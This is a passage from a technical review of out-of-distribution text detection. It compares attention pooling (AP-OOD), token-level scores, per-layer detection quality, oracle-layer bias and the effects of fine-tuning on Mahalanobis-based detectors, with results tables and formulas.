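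They also allow several queries per head, with the weights spread over all pairs of tokens and queries. This makes each head more flexible but can cause overfitting when there are only about 10,000 familiar texts.

### Results on summarisation

The main experiment follows the set-up in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022). The model is PEGASUS-large, whose encoder reads an article and whose decoder writes a summary. The familiar data are XSUM, a set of BBC news articles with short summaries. Ren and colleagues averaged the final-layer vectors of the encoder (the "input" score) or the decoder (the "output" score) and applied the class-free Mahalanobis distance. AP-OOD uses the encoder and decoder output vectors without averaging them first. The AP-OOD paper does not test earlier layers.

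Hofmann and colleagues fitted the queries on 100,000 familiar texts. Besides the Mahalanobis distance, they tested a nearest-neighbour score (KNN) and Deep SVDD, a small network trained to map familiar vectors close to a single point. All three work on mean-pooled vectors. The table gives FPR95 in percent for the input scores, with familiar text as the positive class.

| Method | CNN/Daily Mail (news) | Newsroom (news) | Reddit (stories) | Samsum (chats) | Mean |
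|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 92.16 | 64.02 | 2.43 | 0.17 | 39.69 |
| KNN | 99.39 | 88.49 | 51.26 | 3.09 | 60.56 |
| Deep SVDD | 74.20 | 36.05 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 27.84 |
| AP-OOD | 12.88 | 5.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.67 |

Almost all of the gain over the Mahalanobis distance comes from the two news sets, which differ from the BBC articles only in publisher. The Mahalanobis distance already separated chats and Reddit stories from BBC articles nearly perfectly.

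On the output side, AP-OOD reached a mean FPR95 of 16.26%, compared with 32.33% for Deep SVDD and 41.51% for the Mahalanobis distance. Two scores based on the decoder's word probabilities did worse, with 63.21% for perplexity and 56.30% for entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. On Newsroom outputs, however, Deep SVDD did better than AP-OOD, with an FPR95 of 20.67% compared with 28.18%.

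Unlike in the counterexample, the mean still contained the difference between publishers. Ren and colleagues trained a logistic regression to separate the mean-pooled vectors of XSUM articles from those of general web text. On CNN/Daily Mail it reached an AUROC of 0.997, while the Mahalanobis distance on the same vectors reached 0.651 because it gave too little weight to the directions that showed the difference. At least part of AP-OOD's advantage on these data probably comes from finding better directions.

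The temperature experiments suggest that uneven token weights help when only familiar text is available for training. Mean FPR95 on the inputs was 58.64% at $\beta = 0$, 3.96% at 0.25, 5.91% at 0.5, 10.94% at 1 and 18.16% at 2. The result at $\beta = 0$ is worse than that of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, so comparing against it exaggerates the benefit of attention. That run appears to have used 256 heads for 1,024 dimensions, and the loss does not encourage the heads to cover different directions.

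On inputs, FPR95 on CNN/Daily Mail rises from 11% to 63% as $\beta$ goes from 0.25 to 2, so Hofmann and colleagues are generous in calling the method relatively insensitive to $\beta$ over this range. The best value also differs between inputs and outputs. On outputs, 0.5 gave 16.55% and 0.25 gave 33.68%. Familiar text alone offers no obvious criterion for choosing $\beta$ or the number of heads and queries. Hofmann and colleagues chose them by AUROC on a validation set of outside text, even in the experiments they call unsupervised. The queries never trained on that text, but the method still needed some unfamiliar examples.

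### Smaller gains on translation

On English-to-French translation, with a smaller transformer trained on the WMT15 corpus, AP-OOD had a lower mean FPR95 than the best earlier method on both outputs and inputs. On outputs, AP-OOD had 70.37% and perplexity had 77.08%. On inputs, AP-OOD had 75.25% and KNN had 80.27%. In all four cases, the detector accepts at least seven in ten unfamiliar sentences on average.

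The test sets are part of the reason. Ren and colleagues point out that the translation datasets consist of single sentences, which vary less between datasets than whole articles do because they are short. Three of the eight unfamiliar sets are themselves test sets from the WMT benchmark, and on one of them, newstest2014, the Mahalanobis distance on inputs has an AUROC of 0.49. Legal text is also hard, because Ren and colleagues found that 48.8% of its single words overlap with the training data, the highest share of any test set. AP-OOD does help where the domain is more distinct. On IT text, it lowered input FPR95 to 21.85%, from 35.00% with KNN.

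Token weights also have less to recover in short sentences, because one odd token already makes up a larger share of the mean. Nobody has tested this by varying length within one dataset, so it remains a plausible contributing cause. Hofmann and colleagues' own explanation is that perplexity is a stronger competitor in translation. A source sentence restricts its translation much more than an article restricts its summary, so high perplexity more often signals a real problem.

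The AP-OOD paper also reports results for Pythia-160M, a small left-to-right language model. The familiar text was the Pile, the broad corpus the model was trained on, and the unfamiliar sets included forum posts, company reports and clinical notes. Mean AUROC was 0.867 for AP-OOD, 0.776 for perplexity and 0.678 for the Mahalanobis distance. FPR95 improved less, from 59.25% with perplexity to 55.81% with AP-OOD. These results are encouraging, but a test on such a small model is weak evidence about current language models.

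### Training with auxiliary outliers

If some unfamiliar text is available, AP-OOD can train on it. The supervised variant treats $\exp(-d^2)$ as the probability that a text is familiar, and its loss over $N$ familiar and $N'$ auxiliary texts is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} = \frac{1}{N+N'}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} d^2(x_i) - \lambda\sum_{i=N+1}^{N+N'}\log\!\big(1-e^{-d^2(x_i)}\big)\right].$$

An auxiliary text at distance zero makes the second sum infinite, so the queries cannot all shrink to zero and the log-norm term is no longer needed. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the auxiliary texts count.

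With 10,000 auxiliary web texts, mean input FPR95 on summarisation fell to 0.11%. Simpler methods were then nearly as good, with 0.97% for logistic regression and 0.67% for Deep SAD, a version of Deep SVDD that also trains on outliers. Attention pooling therefore adds little on this task for a team that can collect outliers resembling the text it expects.

On translation, 100,000 auxiliary sentence pairs from the web reduced AP-OOD's mean input FPR95 from 75.25% to 49.40%, compared with 54.96% for Deep SAD. FPR95 fell from 91.07% to 11.63% on the Koran, but rose from 61.55% to 79.79% on medical text and from 89.19% to 95.91% on legal text. Auxiliary outliers fit the boundary to the kind of unfamiliar text they represent, and can make the detector accept more unfamiliar text of other kinds.

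### Scoring tokens before pooling them

A detector can also avoid the counterexample without learned weights by scoring each token before combining the scores. Suppose a single mean and covariance are fitted to all the familiar tokens, which vary widely along the diagonal through (1, 1) and hardly at all perpendicular to it. With the paper's noise level, the average squared Mahalanobis distance is 2 for familiar tokens and about 200 for unfamiliar ones. The counterexample is an argument against averaging before scoring, and learned weights are only one remedy. Hofmann and colleagues did not compare AP-OOD with a detector of this type, so it is unclear how much the learning contributes.

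*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) applies this method to generated answers, averaging the Mahalanobis distances of their tokens within each layer. It does so to predict whether an answer is true, not to recognise unfamiliar input. Token-level scores can also miss an anomaly, because a text whose tokens are familiar individually but occur in an unfamiliar combination, like the one with both tokens near (1, 1), gets a low score.

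TokenCore, an anomaly detector by Cao and colleagues, stores the vectors of normal tokens and scores each new token by its distance to the nearest one. Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *SIM* that this misses subtle errors because measuring distance over the whole vector dilutes a deviation in a few coordinates, much as the mean dilutes a single odd token. Pretrained encoders also give similar vectors to "am" and "is", so a grammatical error may barely change the token's vector. Their detector splits each token vector into blocks and trains a small network on artificial anomalies placed close to normal tokens.

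The best way to combine token scores depends on how many tokens are anomalous. *DiFA* (Qian, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compares several rules for combining the same token scores on three datasets. The scores came from BERT vectors and features of spelling and local context. The table shows AUROC for whole documents. The learned mixture in the last row combines the maximum, top-k and two other rules with weights that depend on the document.

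| Rule | Spam | Reviews | Grammar errors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.797 | 0.933 | 0.758 | 0.830 |
| Maximum | 0.895 | 0.971 | 0.706 | 0.857 |
| Top-k (the highest scores only) | 0.871 | 0.973 | 0.769 | 0.871 |
| Learned mixture | 0.907 | 0.978 | 0.731 | 0.872 |

The maximum does much better than the mean on spam, where a document may contain just one corrupted string, but worse on grammar errors. The learned mixture has almost the same average AUROC as top-k, but it is clearly better on a second measure that gives more weight to the highest-scoring documents. These datasets contain local faults in otherwise ordinary text, while AP-OOD's benchmarks contain whole documents from other sources, so neither set of results shows which approach would work better on the other kind of anomaly.

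## How detection quality changes from layer to layer

The pooling comparisons so far mostly used a model's last layer, but a detector can compute the same score on any of the eleven earlier hidden layers of a 12-layer encoder. To compare layers, one keeps the model, pooling rule, score and texts fixed, repeats the fitting and the test at each layer, and plots AUROC against layer number to get a layer curve.

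### BERT and RoBERTa without fine-tuning

Xu and colleagues measured detection quality at each of the 12 layers of the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa, using the pretrained models without fine-tuning or class labels. At each layer, they represented a text by either its CLS vector or the mean of its token vectors, and fitted a one-class support vector machine to the familiar texts. In the first of two tests, the familiar texts were film-review sentences from SST, and the unfamiliar ones were 500 texts from each of four other corpora: newsgroup posts, image captions and two collections of sentence pairs for inference tasks. The second test used CLINC150, with 15,000 familiar queries for fitting, and 4,500 familiar and 1,000 out-of-scope queries for testing.

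The table gives the best and worst layer for every case, with each layer's AUROC in brackets. Layer 1 is the first layer above the word embeddings and layer 12 is the last.

| Model and pooling | SST, best | SST, worst | CLINC150, best | CLINC150, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, CLS | 12 (0.927) | 2 (0.626) | 7 (0.623) | 3 (0.543) |
| BERT, mean | 12 (0.817) | 9 (0.507) | 1 (0.646) | 10 (0.554) |
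| RoBERTa, CLS | 12 (0.898) | 3 (0.629) | 8 (0.589) | 3 (0.510) |
| RoBERTa, mean | 12 (0.878) | 5 and 9 (0.672) | 2 (0.599) | 12 (0.516) |

On SST, the last layer has the highest AUROC in all four cases, by a margin that depends on the pooling rule. With the CLS vector, BERT's AUROC rises fairly steadily from the lower layers to the last. With mean pooling, RoBERTa's AUROC stays between 0.67 and 0.71 from layer 1 to layer 11, then jumps to 0.878 at layer 12. BERT's AUROC with mean pooling is close to chance at layers 9 and 10 but reaches 0.817 at layer 12. One layer's detection quality is therefore a poor guide to that of the layer next to it.

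On CLINC150, the last layer never gives the best detection. With mean pooling on RoBERTa, the pattern across layers is almost the opposite of that on SST, with AUROC highest at layer 2 and lowest at layer 12. Xu and colleagues conclude that the best layer depends on the dataset, and that some unfamiliar texts stand out by their meaning and others by their grammar or vocabulary.

That conclusion holds, but the two possible mistakes lower AUROC by different amounts. Keeping the last layer for CLINC150 loses between 0.008 and 0.083 AUROC compared with the best layer, depending on the model and pooling rule. Switching to the best CLINC150 layer and then testing on SST loses between 0.069 and 0.190. The last layer is therefore the safest fixed choice in these data. Even with the best layer, the CLINC150 detector is not useful, since its AUROC is at most 0.646.

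In one of the paper's examples, the best single-layer BERT detector, which uses the mean at layer 1, ranked the out-of-scope query "can you tell me how to solve simple algebraic equations with one variable" among the most familiar quarter of test texts. Xu and colleagues attribute this error to the opening words, a pattern that occurs often in the familiar queries. A simple detector based on word frequencies flagged the query correctly.

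On SST, the CLS vector beats the mean at the last layer of both models, by 0.11 for BERT and 0.02 for RoBERTa. In the *TEXT-ADBENCH* comparison, the mean of an untuned BERT beat its CLS vector on most tasks, which suggested that the mean was the safer default for encoders without fine-tuning. Differences in text length may contribute to the disagreement, but the layer-by-layer experiment does not isolate that effect. Xu and colleagues also report that BERT's single layers generally do better than RoBERTa's, and suspect that next-sentence pretraining is the reason. BERT is ahead at 11 of the 12 layers on CLINC150 with the CLS vector, but RoBERTa is ahead at all 12 on SST with the mean.

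These figures depend on the detector as well as the layer. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, a one-class support vector machine on raw vectors does not rescale the narrow directions of the data, so a layer that looks poor here could still contain a usable signal. The SST test also pools its four corpora, which hides any differences between them.

### Classifiers fine-tuned on film reviews

*Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* tests an encoder fine-tuned on SST-2, the two-class version of the same film-review data. At each layer, the paper computes the Mahalanobis distance, the nearest-neighbour cosine score and the IRW depth, and plots the AUROC of each score separately for several unfamiliar datasets. Detection quality varies a great deal from layer to layer, the shape of the curve changes with the unfamiliar dataset, and the last layer is rarely the best.

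This looks like the reverse of the SST result above, even though the familiar text is nearly the same. The two experiments use different scores and unfamiliar sets, but their main difference is fine-tuning, which reshapes the upper layers around the known classes.

The paper's wider benchmark measures how much the choice of layer affects detection on average, across about 180 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets in four languages. The classifiers are fine-tuned from BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and RoBERTa. The table compares the last layer with the oracle layer, the one that performs best on each test.

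| Score | Last layer, mean AUROC | Oracle layer, mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Nearest-neighbour cosine | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| IRW depth | 0.66 | 0.90 |

Although the last layer is rarely the best, using it with the Mahalanobis distance leads to an average loss of only 0.03. With IRW depth, the loss is eight times as large. One possible reason is that unfamiliar texts in the last layer of a fine-tuned classifier stand out mainly along narrow directions, as Podolskiy and colleagues found, and IRW depth gives those directions little weight. The paper does not test this explanation.

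The gaps may be too small, though. The breakdown by language lists last-layer results for English but not for French or German, so the two columns may average over different pairs. The Mahalanobis-based detectors generally did worse on the French and German pairs than on the English ones, so if only the oracle average includes the French and German pairs, the true loss is larger than the table suggests.

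Detection scores can also be computed from the classifier's output scores, or logits, which come one step after the last hidden layer. On the English pairs, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.92 on the last layer to 0.72 on the logits, and that of the cosine score fell from 0.92 to 0.85. A two-class model has only two logits, so most of the information in the 768 numbers of the hidden state is lost. IRW depth was the exception, rising from 0.66 to 0.73.

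### Why an oracle layer is not a method

Reporting the highest point on a layer curve as the detector's performance is misleading, because finding that point requires the unfamiliar test texts, which are not available when the detector is built. More test data removes only one of the two parts of this problem.

The first part is that the oracle may change layers from one unfamiliar dataset to the next. Let $A_{\ell,d}$ be the AUROC of layer $\ell$ on unfamiliar dataset $d$, with $D$ datasets in total. Then

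$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\max_{\ell} A_{\ell,d}\ \ \ge\ \ \max_{\ell}\ \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}A_{\ell,d}.$$

The left side is the average result when the best layer is chosen separately for each test, and the right side is the average result of the best single layer used for all tests. For RoBERTa with mean pooling, the two tests by Xu and colleagues give 0.739 on the left, using layer 12 on SST and layer 2 on CLINC150. The best single layer is layer 12, with 0.697. To gain the extra 0.04, a real system would have to know in advance which kind of unfamiliar text was coming. For BERT with the CLS vector, the two sides differ by only 0.004, so the gap varies a lot.

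The second part is chance. Each measured AUROC contains sampling error, and the highest of several measurements tends to come from a layer whose error was favourable. With 4,500 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar texts and a true AUROC near 0.6, the sampling error is about 0.010 by a standard formula. If all 12 layers were equally good and their errors independent, the highest measured AUROC would still exceed the true value by about 0.016 on average. With only 200 texts of each kind, the sampling error is about 0.028 and the expected excess about 0.046. In practice the errors are correlated because every layer is tested on the same texts, so both excess figures are upper estimates.

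By this standard the CLINC150 curves contain both real differences and noise. Twelve equally good layers with independent errors would differ by about 0.03 from best to worst, whereas BERT's CLS curve spans 0.08. Its best layer scores 0.623 and its last layer 0.615, a difference too small to distinguish from noise.

Xu and colleagues use the best of 24 combinations of layer and pooling rule as the "single layer" baseline for each model. For BERT, this baseline is the last-layer CLS vector on SST but the first-layer mean on CLINC150. Because an oracle picks the baseline, the comparison, if anything, understates the gains of their own combined detector. A paper that chose the layer for its own method in this way would tend to overstate its gains.

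The oracle figure is still useful as a ceiling for single-layer detectors, because designers can use it to judge whether better layer selection could matter. A fair estimate of what selection achieves requires choosing the layer using only familiar text, or choosing it on one unfamiliar dataset and reporting results on others.

### Decoder-only language models

There is less evidence for left-to-right (decoder-only) language models. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, using the last token's vector at the last hidden layer. The study did not compare layers, but its results show where a better layer could help.

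Without fine-tuning, the Mahalanobis distance at the last layer separated SST-2 sentences from other corpora with an AUROC of at least 0.991 at every model size, and newsgroup posts from other corpora with at least 0.995, so no other layer could add more than 0.01. Liu and colleagues also ran a harder test that treated half of the CLINC150 intents in one domain as familiar and the other half as unfamiliar. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 0.896 on banking and 0.895 on travel, and the 65-billion-parameter model reached 0.951 and 0.959. The last layer's remaining errors are therefore mostly in telling apart topics from the same domain, and any benefit from other layers would have to appear there.

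The same paper shows that the last layer can have very different properties in different model families. On CLINC150, the average cosine similarity between the last-layer vectors of different sentences was 0.999 for RoBERTa-large and 0.473 for LLaMA-7B. Similarity as high as RoBERTa's makes the cosine score less effective. On SST-2 without fine-tuning, RoBERTa-large had an AUROC of 0.919 with the cosine score and 0.971 with the Mahalanobis distance, while LLaMA-7B had 0.990 and 0.991. A layer curve for one score may therefore not carry over to another score, or from an encoder to a language model.

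Full layer sweeps on language models exist for tasks other than detection. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used the vectors from every layer of several models for 32 tasks in classification, clustering and reranking (sorting search results by relevance). The models included BERT and the decoder-only Pythia and Llama 3. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle of the network.

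A layer that works well for these tasks may not work well for detection. Classification and clustering need vectors that group texts by meaning, while detection needs the vectors of familiar texts to lie in a region apart from those of unfamiliar texts. For example, BERT's intermediate layers did better than its last in the embedding tasks of Skean and colleagues, yet its last layer was the best detector on SST. The result for language models is a reason to test middle layers, especially for new topics in a familiar domain, but it doesn't establish that they are better for detection.

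A smaller experiment in the same paper bears more directly on unusual input. Skean and colleagues measured how widely the token vectors of one prompt spread out at each layer of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. They compute the matrix of inner products between the token vectors, divide its eigenvalues by their sum to get shares $p_i$, and take the entropy

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i .$$

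If all tokens have the same vector, there is one nonzero eigenvalue and the entropy $S$ is 0. If $n$ tokens have vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, $S = \log n$. In the same model, repeated tokens lowered the entropy most clearly in the middle layers, while random tokens raised it mainly in the first few layers and affected deeper layers less. This is only indirect evidence about detection, because the experiment had no familiar reference set and did not measure AUROC, and repeated or random tokens are much cruder changes than a new topic.

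### Contrary evidence from image models

In image models, the last layer is often a good choice. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* repeats its experiment with a vision transformer, which treats image patches as tokens. With the model fine-tuned on CIFAR photographs, the last layer was usually the most useful, and combining layers improved detection little or not at all. Skean and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classification, where the performance of four vision transformers improved steadily towards the last layer. A fifth, AIM, which is trained to predict the next patch from left to right, performed best at its middle layers.

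Skean and colleagues infer that the peak in the middle layers comes from left-to-right training rather than from the kind of data. Their BERT results do not fit this well, because BERT is not trained left to right and its intermediate layers also beat the last one. By most of their measures, though, BERT's layers differ less than those of left-to-right models.

Older image networks, built from convolutions, behave differently. Lee and colleagues had already found that lower layers often gave better Mahalanobis scores. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, dispute that any single layer is best. They trained ResNet18, a convolutional network, to tell two conditions apart on chest X-rays. They pasted artificial marks onto held-out scans and computed the Mahalanobis distance after every operation in the network.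 Grey squares were easiest to detect in earlier layers, and a white ring at a different depth. The last hidden layer detected the squares poorly.

The measurement was repeated with two real changes in the scans. One network was trained only on scans without medical devices and tested on scans with pacemakers. Another was trained only on scans of men and tested on scans of women. The table shows AUROC for ResNet18 and VGG16, a second convolutional network, averaged over five splits of the data, with the position of the best operation in brackets.

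| Network and unfamiliar scans | Last hidden layer | Oracle position |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, pacemakers | 0.571 | 0.751 (51) |
| ResNet18, women | 0.556 | 0.722 (44) |
| VGG16, pacemakers | 0.558 | 0.764 (40) |
| VGG16, women | 0.552 | 0.763 (43) |

The last hidden layer is barely better than guessing in all four cases, and the oracle improves on it by 0.17 to 0.21. Anthony and Kamnitsas describe the oracle figures as a theoretical upper bound. They also show that combining several layers does not remove the problem. When they tuned the weights of a sum of per-layer distances to detect squares, detection of rings got worse, and tuning for rings made detection of squares worse.

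The artificial marks support their claim better than the real changes do. The best positions for detecting pacemakers and for detecting women are only seven operations apart in ResNet18 and three apart in VGG16, so one well-chosen position might serve both. The networks, images and kinds of change are also far from text. Even so, their main argument applies to any model. A layer chosen because it detects one kind of unfamiliar input well may not detect another kind well. The SST and CLINC150 curves for RoBERTa's mean, which slope in opposite directions, are an example in text.

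## Effects of fine-tuning and of the kind of shift on the best layer and pooling

The last layer was the best detector for film-review sentences before fine-tuning, but rarely afterwards. The main explanation in the literature is that when a classifier is fine-tuned, its last layer keeps the information that separates the known classes and loses much of the rest, while earlier layers and other tokens still contain information about length, syntax and topic. If so, the best layer and pooling depend on how the encoder was trained and on whether the unfamiliar text differs in background or in meaning.

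### What the classification loss rewards

Consider a classifier with a single linear layer on top of the CLS vector $z$. The layer has one weight vector $w_c$ per class and produces class probabilities $p_c$. For a text of class $y$, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to $z$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z} = \sum_{c=1}^{C}\big(p_c - \mathbb{1}[c=y]\big)\,w_c .$$

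The coefficients sum to zero, so the gradient always lies in a subspace of at most $C-1$ dimensions. With the two classes of SST-2, it is a multiple of $w_1 - w_2$, which is one direction out of 768. With the 150 intents of CLINC150, there are up to 149 directions. The loss does not depend on the remaining directions, so information about length or style in them can disappear as the weights change. RoBERTa's classifier has an extra non-linear layer before the final one, so the direction can vary from text to text, but still only information about the class helps reduce the loss.

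This argument shows that background information can disappear during fine-tuning. Whether it does is a matter for measurement.

### Probing a fine-tuned encoder

Chen and colleagues ran their ten probing tasks on RoBERTa models fine-tuned on SST-2, building the text vector in four ways. The table shows accuracy in percent. "Phrase structure" means the sequence of phrases at the top of the sentence's parse tree.

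| Text vector | Sentence length | Phrase structure | Tense | Average of ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLS, last layer | 48.6 | 49.3 | 84.0 | 56.3 |
| CLS, average of all layers | 67.7 | 49.5 | 85.4 | 59.2 |
| Mean of tokens, last layer | 61.7 | 51.9 | 85.1 | 59.8 |
| Mean of tokens, average of all layers | 91.3 | 74.4 | 88.5 | 70.3 |

Averaging over layers alone or over tokens alone adds about three points to the average score. Doing both adds 14, so much of the extra information must come from the ordinary tokens of earlier layers, which only the combination includes. The gains are largest for length and phrase structure, which matter little for sentiment.

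Chen and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance on fine-tuned models to compare the last-layer CLS vector with the average over all tokens and layers, and they treated the two kinds of shift separately.

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Main shift | AUROC, last-layer CLS | AUROC, all tokens and layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB film reviews | Background | 0.699 | 0.976 |
| SST-2 | Customer Reviews | Background | 0.755 | 0.823 |
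| Five news categories | Other news categories | Semantic | 0.834 | 0.838 |
| CLINC150 queries | Out-of-scope queries | Semantic | 0.976 | 0.979 |

CLINC150 left little room for improvement. The news pair is more informative because its AUROC of 0.834 left plenty of room, yet the extra layers and tokens added almost nothing. Among the background shifts, the gain for IMDB is four times the gain for Customer Reviews. IMDB reviews are far longer than SST-2 sentences, so a vector that records length well should separate them easily. The 0.976 on IMDB therefore probably overstates what the method adds when the lengths are similar.

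### Following the loss of information during training

Neither table includes an encoder before fine-tuning, so they cannot show that fine-tuning removed the information. A later paper with the same lead author, *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023), examines this by probing RoBERTa at successive points of its fine-tuning on SST-2. The probes tested whether the vectors still revealed sentence length and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Classification accuracy tended to rise during training, while both probe accuracies and the AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews fell.

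Quantities that all drift during training will correlate even if none affects the others, so changing the training method gives stronger evidence. Chen, Yang and colleagues tried three ways of protecting the pretrained features and measured FPR95 averaged over four background shifts. Familiar text is the positive class for FPR95 throughout this section. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 80.95%. An optimiser designed to reduce forgetting lowered this to 78.39%, a tenfold learning rate for the classification layer lowered it to 76.18%, and training that layer alone before the whole network lowered it to 60.26%.

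All three changes moved the result in the direction the explanation predicts. However, even the best change left it far above the 29.90% of the encoder without fine-tuning, and that change raised FPR95 on semantic shifts from 33.89% to 41.59%.

### Detection with and without fine-tuning

The same paper compares the two encoders on eight pairs of datasets, four for each kind of shift. It calls background shift "non-semantic shift". The table shows FPR95 in percent for the per-class Mahalanobis distance on RoBERTa's last-layer CLS vector.

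| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Without fine-tuning | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Background shift* | | | |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 0.01 | 91.28 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 1.54 | 47.78 |
| Tweets (toxicity) | Wikipedia comments | 44.40 | 88.49 |
| Wikipedia comments (toxicity) | Tweets | 73.65 | 96.25 |
| *Semantic shift* | | | |
| News Category | Other categories | 90.14 | 58.16 |
| AG News | Other categories | 87.64 | 64.06 |
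| ROSTD (dialogue intents) | Unknown intents | 31.33 | 1.06 |
| CLINC150 | Out-of-scope queries | 73.30 | 12.26 |

Fine-tuning made detection worse on all four background shifts and better on all four semantic shifts. A nearest-neighbour score gave the same pattern.

*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) reports a similar split with newsgroup posts as familiar text and seven other corpora as unfamiliar. Without fine-tuning, the Mahalanobis distance on RoBERTa's CLS vector gave an AUROC of 1.000 and an FPR95 of zero on six of the seven. After ten epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, AUROC was between 0.945 and 0.981 and FPR95 between 8.7% and 28.5%.

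The perfect scores partly reflect an easy test, because newsgroup posts are far longer than the texts in most of the unfamiliar sets. The untuned encoder detected every set perfectly except IMDB (AUROC 0.990), the only one with texts similar in length to the newsgroup posts.

Uppaal and colleagues tested semantic shift, which they call "same-domain shift", by splitting one news dataset into familiar and unfamiliar categories. With the Mahalanobis distance, the untuned encoder had an AUROC of 0.550, barely better than guessing, compared with about 0.88 after fine-tuning. The nearest-neighbour score reached 0.816 without fine-tuning and about 0.92 with it, so part of the untuned encoder's failure came from the Mahalanobis distance rather than from the vectors.

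Their angle measurements help to explain these results. In the untuned encoder, the mean vectors of the newsgroup classes were on average 1.5 degrees apart, and texts lay about 4.3 degrees from their own class mean, so all classes formed one tight cluster. Text from another corpus falls outside such a cluster, but a new topic from the same corpus falls inside it. After one epoch of fine-tuning, the class means were about 91 degrees apart, and texts lay about 20 degrees from their own class mean. Both kinds of unfamiliar text can now land in the gaps between classes, but the encoder also maps text from another corpus towards the known classes, which makes it harder to distinguish from familiar text than before fine-tuning.

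Two smaller experiments in the same paper support the information-loss explanation:

- **Longer training.** With IMDB as familiar text and SST-2 as unfamiliar, one epoch of fine-tuning gave a classification accuracy of 93.8% and an AUROC of 0.951. After ten epochs accuracy was 93.9% and AUROC 0.893, so nine extra epochs bought almost no accuracy and made detection clearly worse. Early stopping is not always free, though. On the newsgroups, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 85.8% over the same period, while AUROC for one unfamiliar corpus fell from 0.961 to 0.945.
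- **One step closer to the output.** Taking the vector after the classifier's extra non-linear layer, instead of before it, lowered AUROC on all eight tests with text from another dataset, by 0.008 to 0.018. On the split news dataset, it raised AUROC by 0.01 or less.

### Exceptions with other encoders

The advantage of an untuned encoder on background shifts depends heavily on the model. In tests by Chen, Yang and colleagues, the average FPR95 of untuned encoders on these shifts was 29.90% for RoBERTa-base, 58.72% for RoBERTa-large and 60.61% for BERT-base. Fine-tuning raised it to between 81% and 85% for all three, so the untuned encoder was better in each case, but by a much smaller margin for RoBERTa-large and BERT-base.

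Pollano and colleagues got mixed results from fine-tuning BERT. Their familiar texts were political and entertainment news from one publisher, and they scored CLS vectors with the Mahalanobis distance. Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.638 to 0.885 for business news from the same publisher, and from 0.897 to 0.949 for news from CNN and the Daily Mail. For IMDB reviews, AUROC rose slightly, from 0.799 to 0.814, but FPR95 got worse, from 70.4% to 85.2%. In their discussion, they mention only the deterioration, which they attribute to fine-tuning making film reviews look more like entertainment news.

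The fine-tuned BERT still held the information needed to recognise the reviews. Pollano and colleagues built a second detector from the same model's attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on the others. They used the maps from all 12 layers and summarised their shape as graphs. This detector reached an FPR95 of 12.4% on IMDB but was close to guessing on the other two sets, with AUROCs of 0.521 and 0.568. Structure differed between reviews and news articles, but hardly at all between news articles.

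### Why pooling helps different shifts in the two encoders

Chen, Yang and colleagues also varied the pooling in the untuned RoBERTa. The table shows average FPR95 in percent over the four pairs of each kind.

| Text vector, without fine-tuning | Background shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| CLS, last layer | 29.90 | 70.68 |
| Mean of tokens, last layer | 36.14 | 56.41 |
| Mean of tokens, first and last layers | 36.00 | 47.54 |

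Here the extra tokens and layers improved detection of semantic shift but worsened detection of background shift. In the 2022 experiments on fine-tuned encoders, they greatly improved detection of background shift but barely helped with semantic shift.

The results are compatible because pooling helped most where the CLS vector was weak, and the fine-tuned and untuned CLS vectors have opposite weaknesses. A fine-tuned CLS vector separates topics well but has lost much of the background information, which earlier layers and other tokens can restore. An untuned RoBERTa CLS vector separates corpora with different styles but hardly distinguishes topics, since its class means are only 1.5 degrees apart. The average of the other tokens' vectors, including those from the first layer, carries more information about a text's topic, because pretraining on word prediction shapes these vectors more directly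 and the first layer is close to the word embeddings.

It is less clear why pooling made background detection worse in the untuned encoder. One possible cause is that mean pooling can hide long unfamiliar texts when the reference texts are short. That applies to two of the four pairs, SST-2 with IMDB and tweets with Wikipedia comments, but in the other two the reference texts are longer. The averages do not show which pairs caused the increase. Pooling does not replace fine-tuning for semantic shift, since the untuned encoder's 47.54% with pooling is well above the fine-tuned CLS vector's 33.89%.

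### Combining both encoders

Nobody knows in advance which kind of shift will occur, so Chen, Yang and colleagues keep both encoders. Their score, GNOME, computes the Mahalanobis distance in the pretrained model and in its fine-tuned copy, standardises each, and averages them:

$$s_{\text{GNOME}}(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{s_{\text{pre}}(x)-m_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_{\text{pre}}} + \frac{s_{\text{ft}}(x)-m_{\text{ft}}}{\sigma_{\text{ft}}}\right).$$

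Here $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each distance over familiar validation texts. Higher values in this formula mean less familiar text, while the paper uses the opposite sign. GNOME needs no unfamiliar text, but it runs two models on every input.

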